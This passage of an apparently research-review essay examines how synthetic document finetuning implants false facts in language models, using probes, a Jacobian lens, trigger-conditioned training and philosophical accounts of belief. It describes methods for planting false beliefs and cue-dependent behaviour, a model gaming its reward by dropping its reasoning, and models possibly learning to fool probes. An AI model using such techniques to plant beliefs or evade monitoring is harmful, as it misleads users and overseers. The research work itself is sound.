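| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Fuller character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on 300 answers almost always spoke as Darwin, but its internal representation of Darwin's mistakes hardly changed. The probes and the challenges both indicate that the role-play was shallow. In the other two rows, the models defended false claims about equally often, but the probe score rose more than twice as much in the misaligned model. If the probes track belief, these two models differed in what they believed despite behaving similarly.

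The comparison is imperfect. The characters' claims were about things like the existence of the aether, whereas the misaligned model's probe score is for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, and its behavioural rates cover a wider mix of subjects. On the smaller Qwen3-8B, fuller character training raised the score by only 0.09. Sturgeon and colleagues also caution that truth probes may measure something related to belief, such as how coherent a statement is or how likely it is to appear in text.

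Sturgeon and colleagues found that putting a character in the system prompt changed the representation of truth very little, whereas prompted facts scored high in Slocum and colleagues' experiment. The prompts may explain the difference, since Sturgeon and colleagues' described who the character was and what he could have known, while Slocum and colleagues' argued that a particular claim was true. A standard probe may therefore be reasonably good at detecting role-play and much worse at detecting a model that is temporarily going along with what its prompt asserts.

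### Probes trained to catch the falsehood

Resembling a true statement is a loose requirement, because an implanted falsehood can be like a true statement in most ways and still differ in one that matters. Slocum and colleagues therefore asked whether any single direction in the model's activations could separate implanted falsehoods from truths.

They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. They then trained probes on the activations at layer 15, labeling each statement by whether it was actually true. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on statements about the one left out. These probes are adversarial because they are trained to expose the implanted falsehoods. If a falsehood is still classified as true, the probes have failed to separate it from real knowledge.

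The adversarial probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but they detected none of the SDF facts dated after the model's knowledge cutoff and only two of the five from before it. The after-cutoff facts are weaker evidence of belief, because the model never learned what really happened and so had no competing knowledge for a probe to find or for it to hide. The three before-cutoff facts that the probes missed are stronger evidence, because pretraining had exposed the model to reports of the real events.

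### Distinguishable but not disbelieved

Slocum and colleagues argue that a model may still believe a fact that an adversarial probe detects. A model can represent two facts differently because it learned them differently. Similarly, people often remember whether they learned a fact at school or from a newspaper, and they can believe it either way.

The 20 true implanted facts served as a control because they came from the same kind of synthetic documents, so a probe couldn't succeed just by telling synthetic material from natural text. When the researchers left these facts out, the probes detected more of the before-cutoff facts, although two of those and all the after-cutoff ones still went largely undetected. SDF therefore leaves some trace of where a fact came from, apart from whether it is true.

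To find out what else the probes might be using, Slocum and colleagues broke one of them down with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a model's activations in terms of a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and many of which people can interpret. They examined the 20 features that contributed most to the probe's direction. Some were what one would expect, such as features for conspiracy theories and for false claims about geography. Two other kinds were more surprising:

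- **Hypotheticals.** One feature responds to "what if" questions, such as what would happen if someone pitched a baseball at 90% of the speed of light. It counted towards classifying a statement as an implanted falsehood.
- **Normalness.** Other features respond to whatever is statistically typical, traditional or cautious. These counted towards classifying a statement as true.

The second kind probably reflects style more than belief. The synthetic documents use words of surprise and shock much more often than ordinary web text does, because they tend to present the implanted fact as unexpected but true, and a probe can use that difference. But people believe plenty of things that still surprise them, so a model could represent the fact as unusual and still believe it.

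The hypothetical feature is harder to dismiss. A model that represented the cubic law the way it represents a thought experiment would be doing something close to what Chalmers means by supposing. But the feature is one of many in the probe, and its examples are mostly questions about strange physics, which is similar to the subject of some of the egregious facts. Researchers would need to show that a model's recommendations depended on this feature before treating it as a sign that the model was only supposing. The experiment also implanted 40 facts at once in a small model, with no web pages mixed into the training, so the traces may differ in the 70B models that received one fact each.

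A trace that isn't disbelief now could still lead the model to disbelieve the fact later. Slocum and colleagues worry that a capable enough model that knew about SDF might notice the marks of synthetic data in a fact and conclude that the fact was false.

### Reading words from the middle layers

Probes classify statements that researchers have prepared. A newer method, the Jacobian lens, shows which words a model's activations point towards while it reads or writes. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Sutradhar and Roger used it to look for signs that a model represents a fact as false.

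A language model turns the activations of its final layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Activations in the middle layers are not in a form that this last step can use. For each layer *l*, the lens therefore has a matrix *J*ₗ that approximates how a change in that layer's activations *h*ₗ would affect the final layer. The scores are then

scoresₗ = *U* · norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ)

where *norm* is the model's usual rescaling step and *U* is the matrix that it normally uses to turn activations into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens can include words that the model never writes.

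Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten tokens were on a list of words about falsity. The list had 15 English words, including "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", and 35 Chinese ones, because the activations of Qwen3-8B decode into both languages. They averaged the count over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36. The figures below are from just after the model finishes reading a fact in the marked slot of its prompt.

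| Model | Fact in the slot | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF | False facts from other SDF models | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned | False | 0.013 |

Sutradhar and Roger trained the prompt-conditioned model to accept whatever the slot contains. Its activations showed no more sign of falsity for false facts than for true ones, and the SDF model's activations showed no sign of falsity for its own implanted fact. Sutradhar and Roger found a similar pattern when they averaged over the tokens of an answer that asserted the fact, and when they fitted a separate lens to each trained model.

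This is a point in favour of belief, particularly as the training never rewarded the prompt-conditioned model for low readings on the lens. But words like "wrong" could also be absent because the model was supposing the fact for the sake of argument. The training may also have made the models less critical of their prompts in general. When Sutradhar and Roger put plain falsehoods in the system prompt outside the slot, the count was 1.74 in the original model and a little over 0.3 in the trained ones. Inside the slot, the trained models may have stopped assessing claims altogether rather than judging them to be true.

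Sutradhar and Roger checked the lens against behaviour by telling the models twice that each of 80 facts was wrong. The original model kept asserting the false facts in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained models did so in about half. The lens and the challenge therefore rank the original model and the trained ones in the same order. Within a single model, they agreed less consistently. The version that had also gone through reinforcement learning tended to give up facts with higher falsity counts, with a rank correlation of −0.37. In the version without it, the correlation was about zero (0.03), so the lens did not help predict which facts the model would keep asserting.

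### Effects on other beliefs

Belief in one claim should affect belief in others, and probes can measure this effect without asking the model questions. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes a small study that did this on Llama-3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, using three egregious facts, including the cake fact and the claim that mathematical results depend on location. The probe's direction was the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

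The first finding concerned 40 simple statements unrelated to the implanted facts, such as "Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*." A good probe should give the true statements a probability near 1 and the false ones near 0. The table shows the averages for the larger model.

| Further training on | True statements | False statements | Gap (rounded separately) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
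| Cake fact, 40,000 documents | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| New dwarf planet, 60,000 documents | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Location-dependent mathematics, 80,000 documents | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking dialogues | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Conversations with an assistant | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Real mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Training on false facts narrowed the gap by 0.15 on average, and fitting a new probe after training didn't restore it. Training on real mathematics problems, which contain no implanted falsehood, narrowed it by 0.13 (last row). This makes doubtful the study's conclusion that false facts in particular damage a model's ability to keep truth and falsehood apart. Any large amount of unusual text may have this effect. The gap also shrank more with more documents, although the facts differed too. In this model, nearly all the change came from lower scores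 for true statements, so the model didn't start to accept falsehoods in general.

The second finding was that related beliefs often did not change. In the 8B model, the probability of the cake claims rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but the average for 20 related statements, which the cake fact should have made more likely, fell by 0.02. The dwarf planet fact gave a similar result. Only the mathematics fact changed related beliefs in the expected direction, raising them by 0.16 and lowering their negations by 0.26. In the 3B model, related beliefs rose in all three cases, but so did some unrelated ones that should not have changed.

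This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that SDF models use implanted facts in indirect reasoning, but some of the expected consequences were weak. For example, a new dwarf planet makes it only slightly more likely that schools updated their science curricula in 2025. The probe's numbers also fail Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition, which requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. In the 8B model, the averages for the related beliefs and their negations added up to between 0.87 and 0.98 before training and between 0.80 and 0.88 afterwards. With measurement errors that large, a shift of 0.02 or 0.06 is weak evidence about whether a belief has changed.

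### Neither necessary nor sufficient

An interpretationist can object that none of this bears on what belief is. People successfully attributed beliefs to one another for thousands of years without examining anyone's brain. On this view, if a model acts on a fact in every way a believer would, it doesn't matter whether its activations contain a tidy direction for truth. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations of truth, and that a model could keep track of the truth in a piecemeal way that no probe would find. Chalmers likewise thinks a system can have propositional attitudes without being built around them.

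A dispositionalist can add that an inner mark isn't sufficient for belief either. If "cakes bake at 450°F" had every internal sign of truth but the model kept recommending 350°F, nobody would say it believed the claim. The prompted facts come close to being a real example, since standard probes classify them as true but the model abandons them under a little pressure. Herrmann and Levinstein concede the point in their condition of use, which says that a representation is belief-like only if it guides what the model does.

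These objections count against defining belief by what a probe finds, but not against using probes as evidence. Philosophers in this tradition also differ on what the interpreter may use. Chalmers contrasts Davidson, who allowed only behaviour, with David Lewis, who allowed all the physical facts about a person. Even someone who identifies belief with dispositions can learn about untested dispositions from a model's internal states. If two models have given the same answers so far, but one represents the implanted fact like its ordinary knowledge and the other represents it like a known falsehood, the second is more likely to drop the fact in some situation the evaluator hasn't tried.

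The value of such a tie-breaker depends on the probe, which an evaluator can test in advance on fairly clear cases. The probe should classify an ordinary fact from pretraining as true, and the honey claim as false in a model instructed to pretend it is true. A probe that can't tell those two cases apart can't help when the behavioural evidence is tied. The evaluator has to run this test before anyone trains the model against the probe, since the model could learn to change the probe's reading without changing anything else.

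## Facts that appear in some contexts and not in others

A model can answer every direct question about an implanted fact correctly and still, in other contexts, ignore the fact, reject it or fail to draw conclusions from it. Reported cases of partial implantation fall into four groups, according to what goes wrong.

| What goes wrong | Typical behaviour | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The fact doesn't surface | The model states it when asked but doesn't use it in a task | Training measures meant to prevent stray mentions |
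| The fact doesn't survive scrutiny | The model uses it in problems but rejects it when checking a text | Competition from what the model learned in pretraining |
| The fact depends on a trigger | The model accepts it only when a certain cue is in the prompt | Training that always paired such facts with the cue |
| The fact doesn't spread | The model recalls it but can't combine it with other facts | Unclear for SDF; in simpler training, information stored in layers where reasoning can't use it |

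### Facts a model knows but doesn't use

Apollo Research uses SDF to prepare models for alignment tests, and has worked mostly with gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models from OpenAI. In May 2026 it reported that models often recalled implanted facts well when asked about them, but that the facts had no effect on their reasoning or actions in the tests. For example, a model might learn from synthetic documents that EU regulators prefer defensive programming (code that guards against unexpected errors). When asked to reorganise a web service written in TypeScript, it may never consider the regulators.

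This seems to contradict the high scores that Slocum and colleagues reported on practical tasks. Stronger hints in their tasks may explain part of the difference. For instance, the prompt for repairing a trading algorithm included the observation that retail traders seemed to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels, which comes close to stating the implanted fact about Fibonacci ratios. A task that only falls within a fact's scope provides a much weaker cue.

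Apollo also traced the problem to the standard recipe. The masked tag and the ordinary web pages keep a fact out of conversations where it is irrelevant. They can also keep it out of tasks where it is relevant but nobody has asked about it, so Apollo dropped the tag and sometimes the web pages.

Another remedy was to write documents closer to the task. For example, the corpus could include documents stating that EU rules require a particular kind of error handling when developers reorganise TypeScript services, instead of general articles about regulators. This greatly improved recall in some experiments. Apollo suspects that smaller models need it most, because larger ones tend to represent a concept the same way across settings.

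The most effective change was to put the actual test prompts in front of the training documents, so that the model learned the fact as something that follows those prompts. This worked well with some models, but others began to write like web documents and became much worse assistants, and Apollo largely stopped using it.

Repetition helped too. With the total amount of training fixed at about 20.5 million tokens, three passes through a smaller set of documents often changed behaviour more than one pass through a larger set, even though the smaller set was less varied. Apollo also tried strengthening the fact after training by combining the scores that the original and finetuned models give each possible next token:

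scores = scores_SDF + α (scores_SDF − scores_original)

The term in brackets is the change made by finetuning, and α sets how much to amplify it. Amplifying the change had some effect, but the advantage over a little extra training was too small to justify running two models at once.

These remedies have drawbacks. Without the tag and the web pages, the model again mentions the fact in unrelated contexts, and Slocum and colleagues found that the model can sometimes identify the implanted fact when told that it was recently trained on something false. When documents are written to match a test, the model may also use the fact in that test but not in others.

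It is unclear how far researchers can adjust a fact's prominence without changing how firmly the model holds it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that using fewer documents or adding unrelated text reduced the model's internal bias towards the implanted material, but also affected how well its answers matched the fact. In a similar experiment, Slocum and colleagues maintained belief scores by mixing 8,000 synthetic documents with extra web text, but this took more computing time.

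Some of the problems come from SDF itself. After training, between 2% and 10% of gpt-oss-120b's responses trailed off into gibberish, and some of Apollo's models did worse on standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following. In a comment on Apollo's report, a member of another team described avoiding this by doing the document training before the chat training. With Nvidia's Nemotron 3 120B, that order produced a model that acted on the implanted facts and was as capable as one without them, but it takes far more work than finetuning a finished chat model.

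### Facts that don't survive scrutiny

The gravity model fails in a different way, because it does use the inverse cube law in physics problems but rejects it under criticism.

Slocum and colleagues run this test as a single conversation. They first ask the model an open question, which it answers in line with the implanted fact. They then ask it to identify what is false in that answer and to answer the question again. The gravity model can therefore state the cubic law in one turn and call it false in the next.

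The example conversations that Slocum and colleagues published are about the Kansas abortion vote. The model was told that the text came from a different model "with some false beliefs", but it did not identify the false claim that the amendment had passed. It looked for an error in a side detail, the claim that the vote had triggered a six-week abortion ban. It confirmed that detail, raised the question of whether the ban was still blocked, and repeated that the amendment had passed. The same kind of request that exposes the cubic law can thus fail to expose a more plausible falsehood.

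The request is worded as if something in the text is false. A model that accepts this has to find an error, and in a short answer about gravity the law is the obvious candidate. A useful control would be to give the original model the same request with a correct answer about gravity. If it often rejected the inverse square law, the gravity model's rejection of the cubic law would be weaker evidence that it doesn't believe that law.

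Still, other evidence suggests that the model's earlier knowledge is at work. The critique test weakened egregious facts much more than plausible ones, and Slocum and colleagues saw the same pattern in two other experiments:

- Labelling every training document as synthetic and false reduced belief in egregious facts only, even when the label listed the false statements.
- Adding the false fact to the system prompt of a model already trained on it significantly lowered belief in egregious facts, and slightly raised it for subtle facts and facts from before the knowledge cutoff.

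The second result is surprising because one would expect repeating the claim to help. One explanation is that stating the claim explicitly leads the model to compare it with what it learned in pretraining. The pretraining data includes many textbooks that give the true law of gravity but far fewer reports of the real result of the Kansas vote, so the synthetic documents about the vote compete with them more easily.

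The number of different training documents also matters. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on an egregious fact about "ignore below" comments, once with 40,000 different documents and once with 2,000 documents repeated to take the same number of training steps. Belief on open questions fell from 80% with the larger set to 50% with the smaller one. Belief in more plausible facts did not fall after the same reduction.

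The style of the documents may matter as well. When the researchers rewrote the documents' technical language in everyday terms, belief fell most on the test that shows the model the true and false accounts side by side. Those accounts use highly technical language, so the model may have been less able to connect them with what it had learned. But the rewriting also made the documents more generic, and that alone could have weakened the belief.

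Competition from pretraining is therefore the best available explanation for the gravity case, but nobody has traced it inside the model. It is also possible that the model believes the cubic law weakly and applies a stricter standard when it criticises.

### Facts that depend on a trigger

Sutradhar and Roger designed prompt-conditioned SDF so that the model's behavior depends on a cue. The model should accept whatever fact is in the marked slot of its prompt, and behave like the original model when the slot is empty. Training computes the loss on each document but not on the slot before it.

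The belief rate, which counts a response only if it acts on the fact without citing the prompt, rose with the number of facts in training. These are the rates for Qwen3-8B on simple questions about new facts:

| Number of facts in training | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 |

Beyond the first 100 facts, each tenfold increase in the number of facts added about 0.1 to the rate. The number of different facts seems to matter more than the number of documents about each. In a smaller experiment with 40 facts, going from one document per fact to 500 raised the rate only from 0.21 to 0.32. The run with 500 documents per fact used 20,000 documents, twice as many as the 100-fact run, though the test facts were different. The model apparently learns a general rule that whatever is in the slot is true.

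The researchers had to choose the learning rate carefully to make the rule depend on the slot. This rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and they compared 0.00006, 0.00012 and 0.00024. With the false fact in the slot, all three rates produced the same level of belief after 64 steps. Without it, belief stayed at the original model's level at the lowest rate, but the model still accepted the fact at the two higher rates. Larger steps may have stored the claims in the weights themselves, as ordinary SDF does.

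Sutradhar and Roger also trained on ordinary requests in which the slot was missing, empty or filled with an irrelevant fact, using the original model's answers as the correct ones. When they trained on documents alone, their measure of leakage without the slot was 0.56 even at the lowest learning rate, compared with 0.10 for ordinary SDF models.

The resulting belief is weaker under push-back than one implanted with SDF, and it also depends on how the slot presents the fact. Replacing the usual single sentence with a news article or a policy document lowered the belief rate from 0.77 to about 0.4, because the model cited the document more often.

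They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A response received a reward of 1 if it acted on the fact without naming the slot or the system prompt in its reasoning or answer, and 0 otherwise. Training again included ordinary requests to limit other changes to the model. After this stage, the belief rate was at least 0.69 for all three formats. Under push-back, the model kept asserting false facts in 55% of conversations, up from 47%.

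A model can earn this kind of reward without treating the fact as its own knowledge, as earlier attempts illustrate. One version of the reward gave partial credit for indirect references to the prompt. The model then acted on the fact 95% of the time, but 78% to 93% of those responses cited the prompt. In another run, with a higher learning rate, the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning and reached a belief rate of 1.0. A response with no reasoning has little room to mention a source, so this score is weak evidence of belief.

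Results from a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, are another reason for caution. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, the model followed the slot about 90% of the time, but it was mostly following its prompt and saying that it was. Its belief rate without citing the prompt stayed at or below 0.2.

An instruction to pretend can also become a trigger. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the assistant affirmed a false fact, each preceded by a system prompt that called the fact false and told the model to pretend it was true. Without the prompt, the model did not believe the fact. They suggest that training changed how the model plays a role without changing its usual answers. When they put the same instruction at the start of documents instead of conversations, it completely prevented belief only for egregious facts.

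A model told to pretend that a fact is true can also stop acting on it while the instruction is still in place. When acting on the fact would cause real harm, such a model abandoned subtle and before-cutoff facts much more often than an SDF model did. This is better evidence for the harm test than the bleach experiment, because SDF implants these kinds of facts well.

### Facts that don't spread

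Even a fact that needs no trigger and meets no resistance may affect only closely related answers. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training changed the models' attitudes on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks. Conversations in which a speaker states liberal or conservative views had a wider effect. It also weakened on questions further from the original topics, but it extended to a task that measured gender bias.

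Attitudes may spread differently from facts, since knowing more about factory farming does not determine what to do in a task. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test with plain facts in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They trained six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on short questions and answers about biomedicine and academic research, most of which the models had not known. They then asked the models questions that required combining two of the answers.

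In one example, the model learned that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The new question was which drug targets the genes expressed in embryos. This is a chaining question, because the model has to find the gene before the drug. The other type, intersection, is about what two things have in common, such as which protein carries two different drugs. The model has usually already memorised that answer for each drug.

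The models recalled at least 97% of the single facts, but answered only 5% to 18% of the chaining questions. To find out whether they lacked the information or could not use it, Dai and colleagues copied activations from one layer of a model to another. They took the activations for the entity in the question, here the embryo, at a source layer *s* and used them to replace those at a target layer *t*:

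*h*ₜ ← *h*ₛ

The model then finished its computation as usual. The copying adds no outside information, so a correct answer afterwards suggests that the model already had the information it needed, but in the wrong place. The table shows results on the biomedical facts for the largest model of each family.

| Model | Single facts recalled | Chaining, before and after copying | Intersection, before and after copying |
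|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.6% | 12.4% → 50.4% | 77.4% → 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.6% | 18.2% → 45.8% | 79.5% → 92.1% |

These gains are an upper limit, since the researchers used whichever layers worked best. The models still failed about half the chaining questions, so misplaced information is at most part of the problem. But copying helped much more than asking the models to reason step by step or disturbing their activations in other ways.

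Dai and colleagues propose that training first stores a fact in layers that suffice for recall, while multi-step reasoning depends mostly on the middle layers. With further training, the usable information spreads to more layers, sometimes including the ones that reasoning needs. But once the model recalls the fact correctly, the loss is close to zero and the weights hardly change, so the spread may stop too early. They tested a remedy that trains a middle layer to represent the entity the way a deeper layer does. Performance on multi-step reasoning improved in all four models they tried and nearly doubled in Qwen2.5.

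Their training data were much narrower than those of SDF, so it is uncertain whether SDF facts are confined to certain contexts in the same way. A varied corpus states many of a fact's consequences outright, and Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents did help models use a fact indirectly. The format of the data may matter as well. *From Style to Facts* (2025) reports, from experiments with Google's Gemini 1.5 models, that knowledge from questions and answers generalises much better than knowledge from articles. It also found that numbers can be harder to retain than categories, which might make a fact like the 450°F oven harder to implant. But when Slocum and colleagues trained on conversations instead of documents, the conversations did no better, and they matched the documents only when the training loss covered the user's messages as well as the assistant's replies.

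The language of the questions, by contrast, does not seem to matter. Slocum and colleagues implanted facts with English documents, and translating the questions did not weaken those facts. A model can evidently use an implanted fact in a language that the documents never used and still fail to use it in a two-step inference.

Training can also change beliefs unrelated to the implanted fact. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports some such changes in its smaller model, and Sutradhar and Roger found a similar side effect in ordinary SDF models. They asked about invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, and measured the probability that the model would call them real. The average was 0.008 for the original model and 0.343 for the SDF models, each trained on a single false fact. The models' confidence in real things hardly changed. Evaluators who look only for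 consequences that should follow from the implanted fact would miss this side effect.

### Two routes to a finetuned fact

A model may also have more than one way of retrieving the same fact. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, studied this by running a mixture of two models, the original and one finetuned on new facts. For each weight matrix *c* and each token position *t* in the sentence, they chose which model's weights to use:

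*W*(*c*, *t*) = *W*_finetuned(*c*) if γ(*c*, *t*) = 1, and *W*_original(*c*) if γ(*c*, *t*) = 0

Changing the switches γ made it possible to find where in a sentence the finetuned weights were needed. Copying activations shows this less clearly, because it overwrites whatever the model has computed up to that point.

Most of the facts were about actors appearing together in films. Take a sentence that starts with "Zendaya co-starred with" and leaves the model to supply the other actor. The experiments revealed two routes to the answer:

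- **Enrichment.** While the model processes "Zendaya", it adds information about her co-star to the activations for her name. Later steps can then read it off.
- **Recall.** The model retrieves the co-star at the last token before the answer, even if the activations for her name contain nothing new.

Using the finetuned weights at both positions restored nearly all of the finetuned model's accuracy, while using them everywhere else restored almost none. One route was enough in some models and sentences, while others required both. Recall was much stronger in the Gemma and Llama models than in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia models.

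Nief and colleagues also found that the recall route relies on attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, and on feedforward networks in the last layers, which supply the particular name. The attention part could come from a model trained on the same kind of sentence but without the fact in question. The ability to look up a co-star is therefore partly separate from the information about who the co-star is.

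The results were similar when the training contradicted real film casts, so they may apply to implanted falsehoods. If a model has two routes to a fact, a sentence that blocks one might leave it without the fact when the other is weak. But Nief and colleagues used small models and questions that needed only one fact, and did not study facts that models accept in one context and reject in another, so their results don't explain Apollo's silent facts, the gravity model or the failures of chaining.

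Researchers could still apply the method to the gravity case by asking the gravity model to criticise a text about the cubic law, while switching the finetuned weights on and off at different points in the prompt and the answer. If the answer stayed the same whichever weights were in use, the new training would have no effect when the model criticises the text. If some combinations made the model defend the cubic law, the false law would still be available during criticism, and something else in the finetuned model would be suppressing it.

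## How each criterion judges a partly implanted fact

Three example models have each taken on an implanted fact only in part, and whether they believe it depends on the criterion. A coding model can state that EU regulators prefer defensive programming, but does not apply this when it reorganises a web service. A gravity model uses an inverse cube law in physics problems, but calls the law false when it criticises a text. A slot model acts on any fact placed in a marked slot of its prompt, but only while the fact is there.

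### Verdicts on the three cases

| Case | Behavioural criterion | Dispositional criterion | Interpretationist criterion | Representational evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model: recalled but unused | No belief | Part of a belief | A belief, if the model has no reason to use it in the task | None published |
| Gravity model: used but rejected on critique | No belief | Part of a belief | One view of gravity for calculating and another for criticising | Weak: standard probes marked egregious facts as true less often than other facts |
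| Slot model: held only with a trigger | No belief outside the triggering conversation | No belief without the trigger, an incomplete one with it | Trust in the slot | No sign that the model represents the fact as false |

Under the behavioural criterion, a model believes a fact only if both its answers and its actions fit the fact, so the coding model doesn't believe what it says about regulators. It could still have counted as a believer on Wang and colleagues' four measures, because all of them consist of questions. A dispositionalist would say the model has part of a belief, because it answers as a believer would but lacks a believer's tendency to use the fact unprompted.

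Indifference may explain this. On Stalnaker's definition, how people act on a belief depends on what they want. If the coding model only wants to give the developer tidier code, regulators' preferences are no reason to write it differently. An interpreter could then say that the model believes the fact but is indifferent to what regulators prefer. Asking for code that will pass an EU inspection would supply the missing desire, but it would also remind the model of the fact. A better test would implant a fact that matters to almost every developer, for instance that a common library function sometimes loses data. If a model could state this but kept using the function, indifference would be a poor explanation.

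The gravity model's inconsistency is harder to explain away. The wording of the critique request might lead it to blame the law, but that can't explain the similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had to choose between descriptions of both laws. A dispositionalist therefore counts the rejections against the belief and the problem-solving in favour of it. An interpretationist has to explain why the model relies on a law in one task and calls it false in another. A single opinion about gravity doesn't predict this behaviour well, unless the model is playing along or applies a stricter standard when it criticises.

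The verdict on the slot model depends on whether we are judging one conversation or the model in general. While the fact is in the slot, the model usually acts on it but often abandons it when challenged. An interpretationist considering all conversations would say that the model trusts the slot, rather than list thousands of separate beliefs, because that description is shorter and predicts the same answers.

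Philosophers disagree about how to explain similar splits in people. Crane and Farkas (2022) point out in *The Limits of the Doxastic* that the main accounts all assume the explanation lies in some psychological structure. For a model, an evaluator should first rule out the wording of the test as the explanation.

### In-between belief

Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes Ben, who reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. Ben realises at once that he needs another route. The next morning he drives towards the bridge anyway, remembers the email when he sees the bridge, and makes the same mistake the day after. He also forgets to allow extra time, and persuades his spouse to collect the dry cleaning although his new route goes past the shop.

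If someone asked Ben at breakfast whether the bridge was open, he would say no. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be misleading to say simply that Ben does or doesn't believe the bridge is closed. He had introduced the term "in-between" in *In-between Believing* (2001) for people whom neither description quite fits. An accurate description would list which of a believer's dispositions Ben has and which he lacks.

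We already qualify other descriptions, as when Schwitzgebel describes his computer as stable except when he has recently printed something. Similarly, saying that the coding model "believes that regulators prefer defensive programming" is fair for someone writing a quiz, but not for someone who needs the belief to affect the model's code.

Being in between is different from being unsure. Ben would say without hesitation that the bridge is closed if asked, but he drives towards it just as readily when nobody asks, so he isn't simply 60% confident that it's closed. A model that gave the cubic law a probability of 60% should hedge both when it calculates and when it criticises. If it confidently gives opposite answers in the two tasks instead, a single intermediate probability doesn't describe it accurately.

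Schwitzgebel also holds that once we know all the relevant dispositions, "the case is closed". For the gravity model, this means no further test could reveal which law it really believes. More tests would only show in more detail when it uses each law.

One could instead say that the model's belief changes with the task. Schwitzgebel objects to this view of people because it leaves us unable to describe their general attitude when they aren't thinking about the subject. His objection can be applied to models using Chalmers's distinction between occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given time, and dispositional attitudes, which persist while inactive. In a neural network, the activations would encode occurrent attitudes and the weights would encode dispositional ones. The gravity model's judgements may well change with the task, but its weights stay the same, and the question of what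 it believes in general is about those weights.

The in-between account accurately describes a split in dispositions, but it doesn't explain why they divide where they do. Ben and the coding model may both fail to use what they know, but a note on the dashboard could fix Ben's problem, while fixing the model's could take a different set of training documents.

### Fragmentation

Fragmentation is the view that one mind can hold several bodies of belief, each guiding it in different contexts. Its best-known example comes from David Lewis's "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). Lewis reported that he had once held three beliefs that can't all be true: that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

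*Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) imagines how someone with these beliefs would behave. If asked which way is north, he points at right angles to the street when he is on Nassau Street, but along the track when he is on the train. In each place he acts on a consistent map, but the two maps disagree. Lewis's explanation was that something about how the beliefs were stored or used kept them from all appearing at once.

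Egan argues that attributing one large, inconsistent set of beliefs to such a person would not help. Someone guided by that whole set all the time should be confused everywhere, but this man is confident in both places. The gravity model likewise doesn't mix the two laws. It calculates with one, but its criticisms favour the other.

Fragments can also be active at the same moment. Egan adapts an example from Stalnaker in which a man plays chess shrewdly but gives other people terrible advice. He might do both at once, so we have to say what each fragment guides as well as when it is active. Researchers could try something similar with the gravity model by asking it to solve a problem and, in the same answer, comment on the law it is using.

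Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, propose a way to describe such a state of mind. They imagine a witness to a crime who confidently picks bearded men out of line-ups but, when she works with a police artist, just as confidently produces a sketch of a beardless man. Saying that she believes the culprit had a beard doesn't fit her sketch, and saying that she is unsure fits neither the sketch nor her line-up choices. Saying that she believes both that he was bearded and that he was beardless is not enough either, because that description would fit equally well a second witness who picked beardless men and produced bearded sketches.

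Elga and Rayo therefore use an access table, which lists the information available to someone in each kind of situation. The witness has access to "thin and bearded" when recognising a face and to "fat and beardless" when helping with a sketch. Here is a similar table for gravity, which combines results from the two models that showed the split.

| Task | Law the model draws on |
|---|---|
| Solving a physics problem | Inverse cube |
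| Estimating the chance of finding planets around other stars | Inverse cube |
| Criticising a text about gravity | Inverse square |
| Choosing between accounts of the two laws | Inverse square |

Elga and Rayo prefer degrees of belief to all-or-nothing information. Each row *c* of the table then contains its own probability function *P*_c, and a rational agent in that situation chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

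EU_c(*a*) = Σ_w *P*_c(*w*) · *U*(*a*, *w*)

Here *w* ranges over the ways the world might be, and *U* measures how much the agent would like the result of the action. Suppose a bet wins one point if gravity follows the cubic law and loses one if it doesn't. If the model's probability for the cubic law is 0.95 when it calculates, the bet is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 points and the model should accept. If the probability is 0.10 when it criticises, the bet is worth 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80 points and the model should decline. Its desires are the same both times. If it were pretending, its probability would stay low throughout, and it would have an extra desire to play along only while it calculated.

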